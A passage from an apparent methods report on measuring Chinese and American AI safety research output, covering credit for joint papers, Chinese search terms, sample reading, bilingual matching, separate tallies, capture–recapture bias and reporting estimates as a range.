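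The researcher also has to decide how to credit joint papers. CSET gives each country full credit because outsiders can't see how much each co-author contributed, while ASPI splits the credit between authors. In CSET's data for 2021, papers with both American and Chinese authors made up 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of highly cited Chinese ones. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so China had about 1.65 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Giving each country half credit for the joint papers would raise the ratio to about 1.75. Nobody has published equivalent figures for safety, so a new count should report results with both full and split credit.

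A new count should also keep publications without citation links, which CSET leaves out, because many Chinese articles have none in the databases.

### Search English text with a classifier and Chinese text by keyword

Schoeberl and colleagues recommend running a trained classifier over English titles and abstracts, and searching Chinese text by keyword. They tested the classifier and an English keyword search on arXiv papers that authors and editors had already tagged by subject. Of the papers the classifier picked out, 89% were AI research, and it found 87% of all the AI papers. The figures for the keyword search were 79% and 62%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on arXiv papers, but the gap is wide.

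Schoeberl and colleagues search Chinese text with keywords because their classifier doesn't work on it. They accept the inconsistency between the two halves of the search because a single weaker method would be worse for both. They didn't test the Chinese keywords on Chinese articles, and they warn that the results need careful checking by hand.

Both tools only find AI research. For articles in English, a second classifier then has to pick out the ones about safety. ETO's safety classifier has 73% precision and makes more mistakes than the AI classifier. For articles in Chinese, the simplest approach is to search for records that contain both a safety term and an AI term. CSET's list of 35 Chinese AI terms can supply the AI terms, but it needs updating because it was compiled in 2019 and 2020. It includes four terms for face recognition but not 大模型 (large model), the usual Chinese word for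 systems like DeepSeek's.

None of the 35 terms is about safety, so the researcher has to choose those. Every candidate brings in unrelated work, because the words have other uses:

| Chinese term | Meaning | False hits to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety or AI security | Data protection, content control, AI that detects hackers |
| 价值对齐, 大模型对齐 | Value alignment, large-model alignment | General essays on ethics; 对齐 alone also finds work on lining up images or matching database entries |
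| 可信人工智能 | Trustworthy AI | Policy essays and company principles; 可信 alone also finds trusted computing, a branch of hardware security |
| 对抗攻击, 对抗样本 | Adversarial attacks, adversarial examples | Attacks on malware detectors, which some readers would call cybersecurity; 对抗 alone also finds image generators and electronic warfare |
| 大模型安全 | Large-model safety or security | Data leaks, legal compliance, large models that help run network security |

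ETO's definition also requires 鲁棒性 (robustness) and 可解释性 (explainability). Robustness is a standard term in control engineering, so a search for it will return many articles about motors and aircraft unless the query also requires an AI term.

CSET built its own lists of search terms by searching for a few obvious ones, noting which other terms appeared in the same articles, and keeping those that mostly turned up in relevant work. The same procedure would suit safety research. The terms need checking every year or so, because researchers who wrote about adversarial examples in 2019 may write about jailbreaks now.

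### Read a random sample

Suppose the Chinese search returns 4,000 records. Two people who read Chinese take a random 400 and decide separately whether each record is safety research. If each person accepts 120, or 30%, the search has found about 1,200 safety works, with a sampling error of about 180 either way.

Disagreement between the readers can matter more. ETO's staff and the CSET researchers who checked their labels agreed on 75% of articles. If the two Chinese readers did no better, they would both accept 70 of the 400 articles, and at least one of them would accept 170. Scaled up to the same full set of search results, that gives between 700 and 1,700 safety works. Chance alone could also produce much of that 75% agreement, since two people who each accepted 30% of the articles at random would agree 58% of the time.

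The readers should discuss the articles they disagree on, make the written definition more precise, and read a new sample. They should also read a sample of the English results, so that they judge results in both languages the same way.

Reading the search results shows how much of what the search found is irrelevant, but it can't show what the search missed. CSET's practice is to try its keywords on a set of articles that it already knows to be relevant. To build such a set in Chinese, a researcher could read every title and abstract in a few computing journals for one year and keep the safety articles. If the keywords find 60 of 100 known safety articles, they find about 60% of all of them. The corrected total is then:

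works returned × share that are relevant ÷ share of relevant works found

In this example that is 4,000 × 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 2,000. The same formula reduced ETO's 45,000 articles to about 41,000. The researcher has to use separate figures for each language, because a classifier and a keyword list produce different errors.

### Match Chinese and English versions

A researcher who combines Chinese and English works has to find those that appear in both sets. Zhang and colleagues developed rules for an easier version of this problem, matching an article's record in OpenAlex to its record in Wanfang. They first compared DOIs. For the remaining articles, they compared the title, the journal's ISSN, the year and the issue number. They then dropped the issue number, then the year, and finally used the title alone. They matched 90% of the articles, more than half of them by title, ISSN and year.

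These rules are useful for merging CNKI with Wanfang, but they can't match an English paper to its Chinese version, because the two have different DOIs, journals and titles. Nearly 90% of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues matched also had an English title, but authors have no reason to reuse the exact title of their English conference paper, so an English title can only suggest a match.

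That leaves authors, institutions and dates, and each has problems. Chinese journals print names in characters and English ones in Latin letters, so the different names 张伟 and 章炜 both become Zhang Wei. Zhang and colleagues found names so hard to align that they compared only the number of authors. In the largest group of matched articles, OpenAlex had the right number for just 15%, and most of the errors came from listing only the first author. Sometimes it listed the first author last. Years can be wrong too, and one article from 2012 had a publication year of 2026.

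CNKI or Wanfang would be a better source of Chinese-language papers than OpenAlex. To find work published in both languages, a researcher could convert author names to Latin letters, then flag any pair of Chinese and English papers that share at least two authors and an institution and appeared within two years of each other. The two-year window allows for slow journals. Someone who reads both languages would then compare the methods, data and results, because a group may publish several different papers on related subjects in one year. This rule would miss single-author papers, which need checking separately.

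Many research groups list all their Chinese and English publications online. A researcher can check the rule against a few of these lists to see how many true pairs it finds.

### Keep separate tallies

Papers, theses, government documents and company reports should have separate tallies, with no grand total. A doctoral thesis often contains several papers, so adding the two would count some results twice. Nor is there a sensible exchange rate between a 90-page standards report and a conference paper. The same tallies have to cover every country in the comparison:

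| Tally | What counts as one | Where to look in China | Where to look in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | One set of results in any language | English-language indexes, CNKI, Wanfang | English-language indexes |
| Theses | One thesis | CNKI and Wanfang thesis databases | University repositories, ProQuest |
| Government documents | One document, with later versions noted | TC260, CAICT, state laboratories | NIST |
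| Company reports | One safety result for a named model | Model cards, technical reports | System cards, model cards, technical reports |

For the government tally, a researcher can search the websites of the bodies listed in the IAPS survey of Chinese counterparts to foreign AI safety institutes. The tally should separate documents that report measurements from those that set rules or review known risks.

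The company tally could use the rule SemiAnalysis applied when it reviewed 857 Chinese model releases. According to The Indian Express, the firm counted only specific results for a named model, such as tests of jailbreak resistance or dangerous capabilities, and ignored general claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. Only nine of the 31 releases with a result had it at or before launch, so the tally should also record when each result appeared.

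The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) adds that SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to the model's other sizes and versions. SemiAnalysis also warned against using its percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name versions and sizes differently. A company that tests its main model and releases it in ten sizes would score 10%, while one that releases only the model it tested would score 100%. The number of published results is a fairer measure than the share of releases. Someone would have to apply the rule to American companies from scratch.

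### Why capture–recapture overestimates the total

A tempting shortcut is to estimate the total from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked. If 30% are, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake.

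With publications, two databases take the place of the two catches. Suppose arXiv has 300 Chinese safety works and CNKI has 200, and 60 are in both (all three numbers are invented). The overlap is 30% of the CNKI list, so if arXiv also has 30% of everything, the total is 300 ÷ 0.30, or 1,000. Chapman's formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

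(301 × 201 ÷ 61) − 1 ≈ 991

The two lists contain 440 different works, so about 550 would be in neither. The usual 95% range for the total is about 810 to 1,175 works.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a work's chance of being on the other. This is wrong for Chinese research, because authors who write for a Chinese journal are often not trying to reach foreign readers, so their work is less likely to be on arXiv. The overlap between the lists is then too small, and the method overestimates how many works are missing from both.

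An invented example with a known total of 750 works shows the size of the error. Groups that mainly write for foreign readers produced 300 of them, and groups that mainly write for Chinese readers produced 450.

| | All works | On arXiv | In CNKI | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups writing for foreign readers | 300 | 240 | 50 | 40 |
| Groups writing for Chinese readers | 450 | 60 | 150 | 20 |
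| Total | 750 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so Chapman's formula again gives 991, about a third too high. Applying it to each row separately gives about 299 and 438, for a total of 737, close to the true number. A researcher can't see which readers an author had in mind, but could split the lists by type of institution, such as leading AI groups and everyone else. That would remove part of the error, though authors within each group would still differ.

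Missed matches also push the estimate up. If the matching rule found only 45 of the 60 works in both lists, the estimate would rise from 991 to about 1,314.

The overlap between the two databases can't be used to estimate unpublished work, such as DeepSeek's internal tests, because that work has no chance of being in either one. The estimate is too high for published work and leaves out unpublished work, and the two errors don't cancel in any predictable way.

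### Sources that read Chinese documents directly

Concordia AI, CSET and Ding, in his newsletter ChinAI, are among those who already read Chinese documents and report on them in English. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces a fortnightly briefing from Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit that works on extreme AI risks. *AI Under Heaven—01* is the first issue of a newsletter that ASPI, an Australian think tank, started in July 2026.

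| Source | Scope | How it selects items |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Frontier safety papers, governance documents, safety evaluations | Staff apply written rules |
| China AI Bulletin | Company releases, safety papers, Chinese and international governance, export controls | Staff pick what matters for international coordination and competition |
| ChinAI | Any Chinese writing on AI | Ding proposes pieces and readers vote on at least some of them |
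| CSET translations | Standards, laws and policy documents | Staff choose documents one at a time |
| AI Under Heaven | China's AI industry and strategy | One analyst picks what he thinks is important |

Concordia AI's databases come closest to a count that includes the missing work. They keep papers, governance documents and evaluations apart, as the separate tallies do. Concordia AI's review of 2024 drew on papers from April 2023 to mid-December 2024 and more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. But Concordia AI's scope is narrow. *The State of AI Safety in China* leaves out papers on smaller models. It also leaves out autonomous weapons, so the military articles in CNKI on unreliable AI would not qualify.

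The newsletters are better for finding documents than for counting them. ChinAI's readers voted for one issue to cover the CAICT evaluations, and such votes favour whatever interests English-speaking subscribers that week. The China AI Bulletin has a regular section on Chinese safety papers, but a fortnightly briefing has room for only a small share of them.

Comparing one's own list with these sources is still a useful test. If the government tally lacks a document that Concordia AI has logged, the search needs widening. Capture–recapture would fail here too, but this time its estimate of the total would be too low, because two newsletters that both cover important documents will include many of the same ones, making the overlap too large.

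### Counting without CNKI

CNKI's main journal database stayed open to overseas subscribers in 2023, so a researcher at a subscribing university may be able to search it by hand even without bulk records. A co-author at a Chinese university could run the same searches and also search the thesis database, which foreign users lost access to.

Researchers who lose access to CNKI can use other Chinese databases to find articles in core journals. Of the 1,987 core journals on Peking University Library's list, CNKI includes 1,979 and VIP, another large database, includes 1,968, according to Zhang and colleagues. Wanfang also includes most of them. This only works if Wanfang or VIP grants access, and it is unclear how easily foreign researchers can get bulk records from either.

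A researcher without access to any of the three can sample journals. Many Chinese journals put their contents pages on their own websites, often with English abstracts. If 200 journals might publish AI safety work, and a random 20 of them carried 45 safety articles in 2025, then all 200 carried about 450. The estimate is rough because a single special issue on large models could account for half of the 45 articles. Sampling more journals would reduce this problem, and each one takes only an hour or two to read through.

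Theses are much harder to reach without CNKI or Wanfang. If nobody on the project can search for them, the researcher should record the number of theses as "unknown", because a reader could mistake a zero or a blank for a finding.

### Report a range

A researcher can report a range, because a single total would hide the choices behind it. In the invented Chinese search, the middle estimate was 2,000 works. The low estimate counts only the 700 articles that both readers accepted and assumes that the keywords found 70% of relevant work, which gives 1,000. The high estimate counts all 1,700 articles that at least one reader accepted and assumes that the keywords found only 50%, which gives 3,400. The test on 100 known articles put the share found at 60%, but a test of that size can't narrow the range further than 50% to 70%.

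If the matching step then shows that 10% of the Chinese works also exist in English, the number of additional works is between 900 and about 3,100, with a middle estimate of 1,800. Both ends of this range assume two errors in the same direction, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle. A researcher can put all three figures into the break-even calculation to see whether the ranking of two countries depends on which figure is right.

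The range should exclude unpublished company work, because nobody can put a number on it and widening the range to allow for it would wrongly imply that someone had measured it. The researcher should publish the range with the definition, the search terms, the databases and the date of each search, so that others can repeat the count. The date matters because a database can lose a source, as CSET's corpus lost CNKI. CSET advises treating any such result as open to revision and avoiding conclusions that go beyond the data.
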